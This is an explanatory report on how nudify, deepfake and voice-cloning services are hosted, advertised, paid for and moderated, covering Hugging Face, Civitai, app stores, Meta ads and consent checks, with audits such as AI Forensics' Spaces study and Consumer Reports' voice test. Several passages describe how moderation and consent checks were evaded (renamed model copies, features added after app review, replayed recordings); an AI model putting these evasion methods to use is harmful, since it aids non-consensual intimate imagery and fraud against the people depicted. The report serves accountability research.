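When someone retrains an open model to remove its safeguards, hosting sites largely determine how easily other people can find the result. Civitai specialises in image generators and the add-on files that turn them into variants. GitHub mainly stores code, including face-swapping programs. Hugging Face stores almost anything to do with AI. By July 2026 it held more than 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million small apps called Spaces, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit for AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026).

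### Storing a file and running it

eSafety's *Hugging Face* guide, from Australia's online safety regulator, explains the difference between the site's stored models and its Spaces. Developers download a stored model and build their own product around it. A Space is a finished app, such as an image editor, that most people can use in a web browser without installing anything or writing code.

If someone downloads a variant and runs it at home, the hosting site can see only what is on the model's page: the file, its description, any sample pictures and the number of downloads. If they use a Space instead, computers provided by Hugging Face receive their photo and request and send back the finished picture. In principle, someone could check the request or the picture, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But Hugging Face leaves it to the member of the public who wrote the app and chose its model to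 add a filter.

Hugging Face scans models for malicious code through a partner, Protect AI, and shows users the results before they download anything. The scan protects only the person downloading the file, so a model made to depict someone's classmate would pass.

### What the rules forbid

Hugging Face bans sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people in it, and any sexual content involving minors. Its policy is less clear on whether users may upload a model that simply reproduces a real person's face. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against content published without the consent of "the people represented", and conclude that all the models of real people they found on the site probably broke it. In *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025), 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models.

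Until May 2025, Civitai allowed models of real people but banned showing anyone "in any mature or suggestive context". Hawkins and colleagues point out that this rule covered only what visitors could see on the site. Someone could upload a model trained on explicit pictures of an actress, as long as the sample images showed her clothed.

GitHub changed its rules in 2024. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* aimed to address tools used for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and disinformation while protecting valuable research. Staff at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, then asked the developer of one deepfake program for "a few modifications". They expected projects to stop linking to sites that promote and distribute NCII. The developer threatened to withdraw the program from the public and give it only to "VIP customers", and the staff replied that they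 hoped it would stay public and open source. Removing these links makes it harder to use a program's page to promote abuse, but people can still use the program to put a woman's face into a pornographic video.

### Almost 35,000 models of real people

For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins and colleagues collected the public records of every model variant on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these variants, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened. An initial check showed that almost all were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. Some of those people were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

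The researchers chose not to run the models, for ethical reasons, so they had to infer each one's purpose from its labels. About 14.5 per cent were tagged "sexy", but only 0.2 per cent "nude". These figures are a poor guide to how people used the models, because Civitai's rules gave uploaders a good reason to avoid such words. Download counts are also a poor guide, since one download may lead to no pictures or to thousands.

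The study's finding that 96 per cent of deepfake models target women comes from a different sample. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, and left out those with few downloads. They labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using their names and descriptions. About 2,080 were made to depict a real person, and 96 per cent of these depicted a woman.

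| Variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| All variants in the sample | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Made to depict a real person | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Openly sexual, whether or not of a real person | 222 (4.3%) | 397 (3.9%) |

Civitai had most of the models of real people. Hugging Face had few, but the sexual models in its part of the sample drew about 700,000 downloads a month, nine times as many as its models of real people. A user can combine the two kinds by adding a file for one woman's likeness to a generator trained on pornography. A moderator who looks at either file alone may find nothing that breaks the rules.

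A fairly small group of people supplied most of the celebrity models. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded at least one, about half had uploaded only one. The other half, some 1,400 accounts, uploaded about 96 per cent of the total, including 975 from a single account. Tips from other users came to only about $1,500 in total, or four cents per model, so few people can have been uploading them for the tips. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active uploaders, which would be much less work than judging every file, though banned users could open new accounts.

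Civitai enforced its rules on children more strictly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models on the site made to produce photorealistic pictures of minors.

### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people. It cited pressure from payment processors and new rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media had repeatedly reported that people were using Civitai's models to make nonconsensual intimate imagery, but the payment processors could threaten the site's income.

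Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 of these models. That figure is consistent with the earlier count, since users uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024 alone.

Users began saving copies before the announcement, when Civitai first signalled changes. The company then gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the models, which also gave users more time to copy them. By July 2025, as 404 Media reported, they had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number deleted. The copies had names like "Test model", so searching there for a celebrity's name didn't find them. Users found them through a separate website that matched each model's old name or address to its new location.

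404 Media's reporter found the copies by using that website with Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models. The list included each file's hash, a digital fingerprint of the kind providers use to recognise known abuse images. An exact copy has the same hash as the original, so Hugging Face could have checked its own files against the list. Uploaders can defeat such a check by changing a file very slightly, but they would have to do this for every model.

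Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. When Transformer covered the story later that month in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report examples. Transformer sent it links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, including one that depicted an actress as a teenager. The company deleted some of the models but left others online, and did not ban the people who had uploaded most of them.

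Civitai's ban probably still put off some casual users, who could no longer browse thousands of these models with sample pictures on one popular site. But people who already had the files kept them, and the reports on the copies don't show how often people downloaded those copies.

### What AI Forensics found on Hugging Face

The Civitai models required a user to download a file and know how to run it, but a Space requires only a web browser. In July 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin published a study of these apps in which they reviewed the code, tested what the leading image editors could do, and recorded what people asked for over a week.

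The code review covered the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. The language model GLM-5.2 read the source code of those that produced images or video, of which there were nearly 500, according to a later Senate letter. Only 3 per cent showed any sign of checking their output, usually with the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. None checked the user's text or uploaded picture.

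The review could miss protection outside the app's own code, such as a model trained to resist abusive requests. GLM-5.2 may also have misread some programs. Three per cent of 500 is only about 15 apps, so a few mistakes would change the percentage considerably, but not the conclusion that filters were rare. A missing filter also matters little if an app's model can't produce nudity.

The capability test addressed that last point. The researchers took the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest and gave each one a picture of a clothed woman, AI-generated so that no real person would be harmed, with a plain six-word request to undress her. Seven complied. The sample was too small to give a reliable rate for the whole site, and it wasn't random. But these were the apps a visitor was most likely to find, and the researchers used no tricks, so the other two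 might have complied after some rewording.

To learn what people wanted, the researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages and used Google's Gemma 4, an AI model, to sort them.

| Finding | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual requests | 73% of all submissions | 790 |
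| Requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the photo | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Of these, requests aimed at women | 95% | 620 |
| Sexual requests aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

About six in ten submissions were attempts to sexualise somebody in a photo. The others included ordinary jobs such as removing a background. Only 3.6 per cent of the requests involved someone recognisable, which suggests most of this demand isn't for pictures of celebrities.

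The researchers don't know how many of the photos showed real people. Some users may have uploaded AI-generated characters or pictures of themselves, so the share of requests for NCII must be lower than the share for sexualised pictures, perhaps much lower. They checked only some of Gemma's labels by hand and did not publish its error rate. To protect privacy, they recorded nothing that could identify users, so someone who reworded a request after each error message would count several times.

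Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73 per cent a lower bound because they did not advertise their apps as sexual. It is a reasonable lower bound for apps that do advertise themselves that way, but it may not be one for image editors in general. An unknown editor on Hugging Face could attract an unusually large share of sexual requests, because someone whose request ChatGPT has refused may try every free app they can find, while someone who wants to remove a background can use almost any editor.

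Together, the tests are good evidence that people could easily find apps able to undress someone in a photo, and that many wanted to use them. The tests can't show how many such pictures Hugging Face's apps produced, because the only test that observed users gave them no pictures.

The researchers also found posts on the site that compared undressing services by cost, anatomical accuracy and how well they preserved the person's face. These posts would be much easier for a moderator to judge than models are, because the people who write them say openly what the services are for.

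### Testing the apps automatically

In August, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) described a way for Hugging Face to find such apps itself. A program sends the app a test photo with a request to undress the person, then checks the result for the same face and for sexual content.

To compare the faces, a recognition model turns each one into a list of numbers. If a is the list for the test photo and b the list for the result, a common measure of their similarity is s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is close to 1 when the faces match. A separate classifier gives the result a score, n, for sexual content. The program flags the app only if both s and n are above chosen thresholds. It would not flag an app that turns the photo into a nude of an imaginary woman, because the faces would not match, or one that puts the woman in the photo in a winter coat, because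 n would be low.

This approach avoids having to determine consent from a picture, which a filter can't do. An app that will undress anyone in a photo has no way to check whether that person agreed. The test examines the app rather than its users, so Hugging Face could run it without looking at anyone's private photos.

Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge several limitations of the test. The threshold for matching faces is arbitrary. A nudity detector can miss degrading pictures in which the person stays dressed, and some users of their Spaces asked for such pictures. The test also misses apps that make sexual pictures of a celebrity without an uploaded photo, although a program that recognises celebrities could help catch those. An app's owner might also change its model after the app passes, so Hugging Face would have to repeat the test.

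Bouchaud and Faddoul disputed some people's argument that nobody could moderate Spaces because each one runs whatever code its author wrote. They replied that 83 per cent of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a toolkit that usually lets another program operate the app. They built a working version of their detector, which found several Spaces that could undress people in images. They did not publish how many apps it tested or how often it was wrong, so it's hard to say how well it would work across the whole site.

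### Hugging Face's answer and the official inquiries

Hugging Face acknowledged to the magazine WIRED a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards, and said it was working on the problem. It also said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan results across the whole platform. Senator Maggie Hassan quotes both statements in a letter for the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

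Testing an app now and then is much easier than checking every request in strangers' apps, so the detector doesn't disprove the company's claim about filtering. But the company could use such tests to find many of the riskiest apps and require their authors to add a filter.

Hassan wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July, two days after the audit came out. She asked how it reviewed Spaces before they became public, how many it had found that could produce NCII, how many it had removed, and what prevented it from filtering. She set a deadline of 20 August. Hugging Face does not appear to have published an answer.

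France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the broadcasting and internet regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that handles reports of illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

### General-purpose models and private copies

Even if Hugging Face deleted every app labeled a nudifier, it would still host many that can undress people. The seven editors that complied in the capability test came from the site's ordinary image-editing category, which people also use to restore family photos. Deleting all of them would take useful tools away from people who had done nothing wrong. Requiring a filter on the finished picture would be less drastic, but someone would have to pay for the extra computing, and the filter would block some legitimate work.

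The site has the same trouble with language models that help people break into computers. Its policy bans models designed for unauthorised access or for writing malicious code, but the site still hosts thousands of models without safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, points out that missing safeguards alone don't show what a model was designed for.

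In early October, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker found others on the site with similar advertising, and the company did not explain why it had not removed these too. Nvidia, which has bought Hugging Face, now has to decide how to treat such models.

A ban based on a model's stated purpose is fairly easy to apply, but uploaders can evade it by saying less about the model, as the people who copied Civitai's models did by giving them dull names. A ban based on what a model can do is harder to evade, but it would cover most capable image editors and general-purpose models that someone could retrain for abuse. For image editors, the most workable rule may be to store the model but run it for visitors only with a filter. People who know how to use the weights could still get them, but other visitors would no longer have a free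 undressing app in their browser.

These rules do little about private copies. Hugging Face lets users keep Spaces private or restrict who can open them, and the audit covered neither kind. Hawkins and colleagues also counted only public models. Hugging Face could scan private files on its servers, but that would mean inspecting the unpublished work of the businesses and universities that use the site.

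## How do nudify services stay in business?

Customers pay a nudify service a few dollars because uploading a photo to a website or phone app is much easier than downloading an open image editor and learning to run it. The operator depends on many other companies, several of which forbid nudify services but continue to serve them.

### From advertisement to payment

Customers may find a service through a search engine, an app store, or an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram. Many of the websites let them log in with a Google account. They upload a photo and pick an effect, sometimes from a menu of sex acts and poses. The service passes the photo to a model, often shows a free sample or a blurred result, and charges for a clear copy or more pictures.

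*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes the first systematic audit of paid nudify websites, a peer-reviewed study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The 20 sites the researchers examined offered features ranging from undressing the person in a photo to showing them in sexual positions. The researchers also studied how the sites made money and, according to Ding and colleagues, found that customers could pay by credit card or cryptocurrency.

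Phone apps charge through Apple's or Google's store, which keeps up to 30 per cent. Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, a January 2026 investigation by a group critical of large technology companies, lists one app at $9.99 a week or $69.99 a year and another at $19.99 a week or $119.99 a year. Both also sold credits.

### Indicator's test of 2 December 2026

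An EU ban on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most visited nudify sites still opened in Germany and Italy that morning. The web analytics company Similarweb estimated that the sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide. Indicator (2025) had reported more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The two lists may differ, and one person can make many visits, so the figures don't prove that the trade has almost quadrupled, but they don't suggest that it is shrinking either.

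The publication then gave ten sites a realistic AI-generated photo of a person. No site rejected the photo for its content. Eight began undressing the person without payment, and six of the ten showed a nude result for free. At least two sent the photo to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

Using an invented person avoided harming a real one, but it also limits what the test can show. The EU ban concerns identifiable people, so a nude of somebody who doesn't exist may not break it. The test also can't rule out that a site's software recognises AI-generated faces and checks consent only for other faces. Nor can it show how many of customers' photos depict someone who never consented.

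Still, nobody could have given permission on behalf of the person in the test photo. A site that always required confirmation from the person pictured would have had to ask for it. Mantzarlis reports that the sites seem to rely mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings. To find out whether they have other safeguards, Mantzarlis proposes that regulators could inspect how the sites process uploads, or the law could protect testers who use real photos donated for the purpose.

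### Why a ticked box is weak evidence of consent

The customer ticks a box to confirm that the person in the photo consents. The site usually has no way to contact her and may not know who she is. Customers who have her permission will tick the box, and so will nearly all of those who don't, because there is no penalty for lying and the site won't produce the picture until they tick it.

A piece of evidence is useful only if it turns up more often when the claim is true than when it is false. For the checkbox:

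odds of consent after the tick = odds before × P(tick | consent) / P(tick | no consent)

If every customer ticks the consent box, a tick gives the site no information about whether the person in the photo consented. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in 100 uploads have the subject's consent and that the box deters one in ten customers who lack it. The site then processes 5 photos with consent and 85.5 without, so the share with consent rises from 5 per cent to about 5.5. The improvement stays small as long as most customers without consent are willing to tick the box.

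A consent checkbox may have some legal use, since a customer who ticks it falsely would struggle to claim later that they misunderstood. It also helps the operator blame the customer. Better evidence of consent has to come from the person depicted. OpenAI similarly requires a speaker to record a sentence of consent before it copies their voice. A nudify site could ask for a live video of the person in the photo agreeing to that particular edit, but it would presumably lose most of its customers.

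### Models, hosting and log-ins

Alibaba can do little about a site that runs Qwen, because the licence on the weights doesn't restrict their use. If the site runs the model on rented computers, only the company renting them out could switch it off. A site can also give its model any name, so investigators can treat the label "Qwen" only as a lead.

Some of these apps also use hosted models. Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, from April 2026, describes a chat app that told users xAI might process their photos and then produced a topless picture of the test figure. Grok's own app refused the testers' requests. The chat app's developer said he hadn't known the model could produce such pictures and had now tightened the moderation settings. If that's true, how strict the filter was depended partly on xAI's customer, and xAI either hadn't noticed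 the results or hadn't acted on them.

Cloud and log-in companies usually ban unlawful or abusive use in general terms, but they handle traffic and passwords and have little reason to look at the images. But they have had plenty of warning about these customers. Indicator audited 85 nudify sites in 2025, then examined ten leading ones late that year. Five used Cloudflare, and six offered Google's log-in. In December 2026, Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on both companies.

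### Payment

A card company can cut off a website's income without touching its software. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay. According to Ding and colleagues, the attorneys general pointed out that sellers of tools for making fake intimate images displayed the companies' logos on their pages. They asked the companies to refuse sellers that had been reported to them and to search for others themselves.

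Card networks already had rules that should exclude nudify services. In 2021 Mastercard told banks that the adult websites they serve must have documented consent from the people shown. A nudify site can't provide this for a stranger's photo. But the rule only works if the bank recognises the business as an adult site, and the bank may never ask for proof of consent from one that calls itself a photo editor.

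Sites that lose card payments can keep selling by accepting cryptocurrency, though probably to fewer people. In the best-documented case of payment pressure, Civitai banned models of real people, but users partly undid the ban by reposting the models on Hugging Face.

### Search and advertising

Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which Google, Yahoo and Bing each led to a nudify app within the first 20 results for three plain search terms. The attorneys general also complained to the search companies, because such searches produced ranked lists of the tools without warnings.

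Some operators reach customers through the names of possible victims. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures and similar material. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudify tool beside the politician's biography, portrait or social media accounts. People can ask a search engine to remove results about themselves, but each request covers only one person and one web address.

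Meta bans advertisements for nudify services, and in June 2025 it announced new technology to detect them. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026) counts at least 11,336 such ads since February. Meta eventually removed 85.7 per cent of them and took no action on 1,616. An ad can bring in customers before Meta removes it, so the speed of removal matters as well as the rate.

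Operators also replace the accounts that Meta closes. Meta blocked the ads for one website, and Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* reports that the same operator had already run 330 more ads through other pages and accounts. According to The Next Web (2026), some advertisers registered under names such as "ddd" and "111", which makes it hard to trace who paid.

Other services bought their ads through a middleman. The Tech Transparency Project found sexually explicit ads for AI apps that listed GatherOne, a reseller of Meta's advertising, as both advertiser and payer. It cites a Reuters report that Meta puts its Chinese resellers on an approved list and doesn't act immediately when its software flags their ads. Operators also use fake accounts to promote their sites without buying ads. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes one network of about 45,000 accounts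 that were very likely automated or inauthentic.

### How the apps get into the stores

Google's store bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even if they are meant as a joke. Until October 2026, Apple relied on a broader rule against "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Both companies review apps before listing them, but operators get past the review by hiding what their apps do.

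In November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes them as innocent-looking tools that revealed a deepfake generator after installation. Some posed as pet photo editors or language tutors, according to *A hidden network of nudifying tools was found lurking* (Priyadarshini, 2026). Developers also commonly add the undressing feature in an update after the app has passed review, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026).

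Many other apps have no hidden features. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores by hand, and 109 could make a fake nude, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Another 16 blocked some attempts and allowed others. An app that can put a friend's face on a film star's body can also put it on a body in a pornographic picture, unless the developer adds a filter. A store reviewer may see nothing wrong with such an app, because its legitimate and abusive uses look the same until someone uploads a nude.

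The stores also helped people find these apps. In its April tests, the Tech Transparency Project entered seven search terms and tried the first ten apps for each. Eighteen of the 46 apps in Apple's results and 20 of the 49 in Google's could undress a woman or show her scantily clad. Both stores suggested searches that led to more nudify apps, and both sold ads for them, although their advertising rules prohibit sexual material.

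By the autumn, both Apple's and Google's app stores blocked the most obvious search terms. For Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), published in October, testers set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy and found 135 sexualized-image apps across the accounts, mostly by searching for ordinary phrases. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that parental controls cut the number of apps from 61 to 24 on Apple's store. On Google's, testers reached 51 apps with controls and 47 without.

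Both stores base their age ratings on developers' answers about their apps, so a false answer can get an app past the controls. The testers approved the downloads from a linked parent's account. A suspicious parent could have refused, but would have seen an app rated suitable for a 13-year-old.

### Where the $3.9 billion comes from

The October investigation put the 135 apps' combined revenue at $3.9 billion, based on estimates from the analytics firm AppMagic. That figure is not the size of the nudify business, though people have since cited it as such. The group's two earlier investigations used the same firm's data and reached far smaller totals.

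| | January 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How testers found the apps | Explicit search terms and a list from CNBC | Seven terms, top 10 results | 14 terms, many of them general, top 15 results |
| Apps counted | 64 | About 38 | 135 |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Average revenue per app | $1.8 million | About $3.2 million | $29 million |

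The number of apps roughly doubled between January and October, while the average revenue per app grew sixteenfold. The October search terms are a more likely explanation than growth in nudify apps, which can't plausibly have grown that fast in nine months. Those terms included general phrases for photo editors and video generators, which bring up very popular products. AppMagic's figures cover everything an app sells, so they include payments for unrelated features such as background removal.

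The group's definition was also broad. EconoTimes points out that it included apps that could add a bikini or lingerie, and that the group didn't specify how many of the 135 apps could produce full nudity. Apple objected to the label for some of the editing apps.

Sherman describes the $3.9 billion as money that Apple and Google made, but the investigation presents it as the apps' revenue. At a commission of 30 per cent or less, the two stores' share would be at most about $1.2 billion. Sherman also names Grok as one of the apps. The group had left Grok out of its April total because Grok's app refused the test requests. But the October average suggests that the total includes large general-purpose apps, whether or not Grok is among them.

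Narrower estimates are more useful. The senators' letters put the apps' revenue at over $100 million, and Ding and colleagues cite an Indicator estimate of more than $36 million for the nudify trade. Even the January total of $117 million includes dress-up and face-swap apps with harmless uses. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this money came from fake nudes.

### What closed a service and what only moved it

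Cities, companies and prosecutors have tried several ways to shut these services down. The table shows the results, including two cases about sites for sharing sexual deepfakes rather than making them.

| Pressure | What followed | Effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco sued over 16 nudify sites, August 2024 | Ten of the sites shut down | Closed those sites | Ding and colleagues |
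| A provider cut off the sharing site MrDeepFakes, May 2025 | The site lost data and ended | Closed the site | Ding and colleagues |
| Meta sued a Hong Kong company over nudify ads, June 2025 | Researchers counted 4,215 more ads from nudify services in three months | Moved the advertising | The Next Web |
| Authorities seized the domains of sharing sites, 2026 | Google still listed pages from them in late September | Closed those addresses | Shultz and colleagues |
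| Apple and Google removed apps, January to September 2026 | Removed apps still worked on test phones | Cut off new customers only | Tech Transparency Project |

San Francisco's lawsuit has been the most successful action against nudify services themselves. Ten of the 16 sites it targeted have closed. The 16 had drawn more than 200 million visits, so the closures may have seriously hurt the trade, but they don't show that the operators have stopped. Ding and colleagues also mention a later suit against a nudify app in New Jersey.

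Meta's case shows how hard it is to sue everyone behind a nudify service. Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) identified two more companies, in Hong Kong and mainland China, that appeared to be linked to the same apps. A judgment against one company would not by itself stop the others from advertising.

There are reasons to doubt Ding and colleagues' argument that infrastructure companies could close nudify sites as effectively as one closed MrDeepFakes. MrDeepFakes had more than 650,000 users and a large archive built up over years by its members, and it said it could not continue without the data it lost. A nudify site needs only a model and a web page, and its operator can set up both again with another host. Nobody has publicly identified the provider that dropped MrDeepFakes or established why it did so. Earlier closures sent the trade elsewhere.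 Members of a deepfake forum moved to MrDeepFakes after Reddit banned the forum in 2018, and when the undressing program DeepNude shut down in 2019, its code appeared on GitHub.

A nudify site is more likely to stay cut off if several companies drop it at once. An operator who loses a host can find another in a day, but one who also loses card payments, search traffic and Google's log-in has to rebuild the whole business.

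Under pressure, Apple and Google act quickly when someone gives them a list of nudify apps, but they have been much slower to find the apps themselves. After the January investigation, Apple removed 27 apps by the testers' count, and Google removed 31. In July, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Within days, Apple had taken down several, Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*.

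Some developers changed their products after the testers contacted them. Two apps that had produced nudes in January produced only bikini images by April, which still appeared to break Google's rules. For an editing app with many honest users, a better filter may do more good than removal from the app store, because removal leaves the old version working for people who already have it.

Apple changed its guidelines on 16 October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked the company about the project's findings. The new guidelines name non-consensual intimate imagery, require apps to prevent it, and tighten the ban on hidden or dormant features. The requirement to prevent such images matters most for face-swap and editing apps, whose developers could previously say they had never intended their apps to produce them. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network*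 (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED's investigation in early November. Outsiders had again found the apps before Apple did, even though the apps had gone through review.

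## What stops voice-cloning, face-swapping and fake-document services from serving fraud?

A nudify service has to advertise what it does, or customers won't find it. Fraudsters can use an ordinary voice-cloning tool, and its provider sees only a request to read some sentences aloud. But fraud, unlike a fake nude, does harm only if the target believes it, so a phone company, a bank or a suspicious relative can still stop a fraud that the provider missed.

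### What each consent check proves

Voice cloning helps people who have lost their speech, and it lets editors fix a recording without calling the speaker back. The software needs only a short sample, so a video that someone has posted of themselves talking is probably enough to clone their voice. Providers can check in several ways whether the speaker agreed to the cloning.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
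|---|---|---|
| Ticked box | The customer promised that they have permission | Whether the promise is true |
| Spoken statement matched to the sample | Somebody has a recording of that voice saying the required words | Whether a person or a program produced it |
| Live recording | The sound reached the microphone at that moment | Whether it came from a mouth or a loudspeaker |
| Identity verification | Who the customer is | Whether the speaker agreed, unless the two are the same person |
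| List of blocked voices | The sample doesn't match anyone on the list | Whether anybody else agreed |

A ticked box is weak evidence of consent on a voice-cloning service, just as it is on a nudify site. A spoken statement is much better evidence, because a scammer with a clip from a woman's holiday video doesn't have a recording of her agreeing to let a company copy her voice.

Checking a customer's identity does little to establish that the person being imitated has consented, but it gives the police a name. A list of people the service refuses to imitate works even if the customer lies about everything, but it protects presidents and film stars, not the ordinary people whom scammers imitate when they call families.

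None of these checks helps when the scammer doesn't need to imitate a particular person. Senator Maggie Hassan's letters to voice companies, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), describe scammers who use AI-generated voices to pose as bank staff, officials or romantic partners. ElevenLabs offers thousands of ready-made voices, including a range it markets as "flirty". A scammer who uses one of these isn't cloning anyone without consent, so the provider would have to notice something suspicious in the script or in the customer's behaviour.

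### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test of products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio and concluded that four of the six companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

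IT Brew (2025) reports that those four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, asked the investigators only to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Descript made them record a statement of consent, though Consumer Reports noted that another cloning tool could produce the statement. Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time for a first clone. The investigators got past this check by playing a recording of the employee, but doing so made the clone worse, and it was not a "compelling" impersonation.

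NBC Miami counts five products with easily bypassed safeguards because it includes Resemble AI. It reports that a custom clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at the other four. Descript had the best consent check but was one of four companies that asked only for a name and email address to sign up, according to Claburn in The Register. Descript might therefore have had little idea who had made a fraudulent clone with its product.

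The test shows that a determined customer could get past the checks, but it didn't measure how often customers did. An earlier test had found the same weakness in checks that rely on a spoken statement. Michigan Public (2024) reported that three tools, including Descript, required a specific statement, and that researchers supplied it using voices they had cloned with other companies' tools. So one company's check depends on its competitors having checks too. In the same test, ElevenLabs blocked attempts to clone the voices of American and British politicians but cloned those of politicians from continental Europe.

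### What changed after the test

ElevenLabs responded by listing its existing safeguards, which included customer screening, a "voice captcha" and a blocked list that had grown to hundreds of public figures, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Consumer Reports' investigators had needed only to tick a box to clone a voice, so the captcha evidently didn't apply to every kind of clone. Consumer Reports then petitioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to investigate companies with weak safeguards, as described in its *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*.

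When a consumer group and law students from the University of California, Los Angeles, tested Speechify again in July 2026, it had added a script for people to read aloud when they recorded a sample in their browser. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports that the testers played a clip that didn't match the script, and Speechify accepted it. Users could also skip the script by uploading a file, and then only had to tick a box and type a name, which could be false.

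The testers cloned the voices of a private person and Joe Biden, and Speechify read out several well-known scam messages without blocking any of them. The complaint calls the script a deceptive safeguard. Speechify may have meant the script only to get a clean sample, but in that case the company had no technical check on consent.

The complaint is one-sided, since it was written to persuade regulators to act, and it gives no success rates. It quotes Speechify's marketing, which offered to "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and promoted an imitation of Barack Obama for pranks. Such marketing makes it harder to separate honest tools from those sold for deception. Speechify's founder started the company to help people with dyslexia, and most of its customers presumably want text read to them, but the company also advertised impersonation.

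Senator Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed in April 2026, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). She asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone a blocked voice it had detected, and how many it had stopped before a clone was made. Outside testers can't find these numbers because they see only their own attempts.

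### The Biden robocall of January 2024

The best-documented misuse of a cloned voice is still the call that imitated President Biden before New Hampshire's primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, pieced together what happened from emails, payment records and an interview with the call's organiser, the political consultant Steve Kramer.

Kramer wrote a script telling Democrats to save their votes for November. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8.57 am on Saturday 20 January. The magician used ElevenLabs to make two versions of the recording and sent them back by 10.13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The next evening a calling company placed 9,581 calls, which showed the phone number of a former state party chair who knew nothing about them.

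Investigators traced the calls through the phone network. An industry group that tracks illegal calls identified the phone company where some of these calls had started. That company named its customer, the customer named the calling company, and the calling company named Kramer. Pindrop, a company that analyses voice recordings, concluded from the audio that it was made with ElevenLabs' software, and the magician told NBC News the same.

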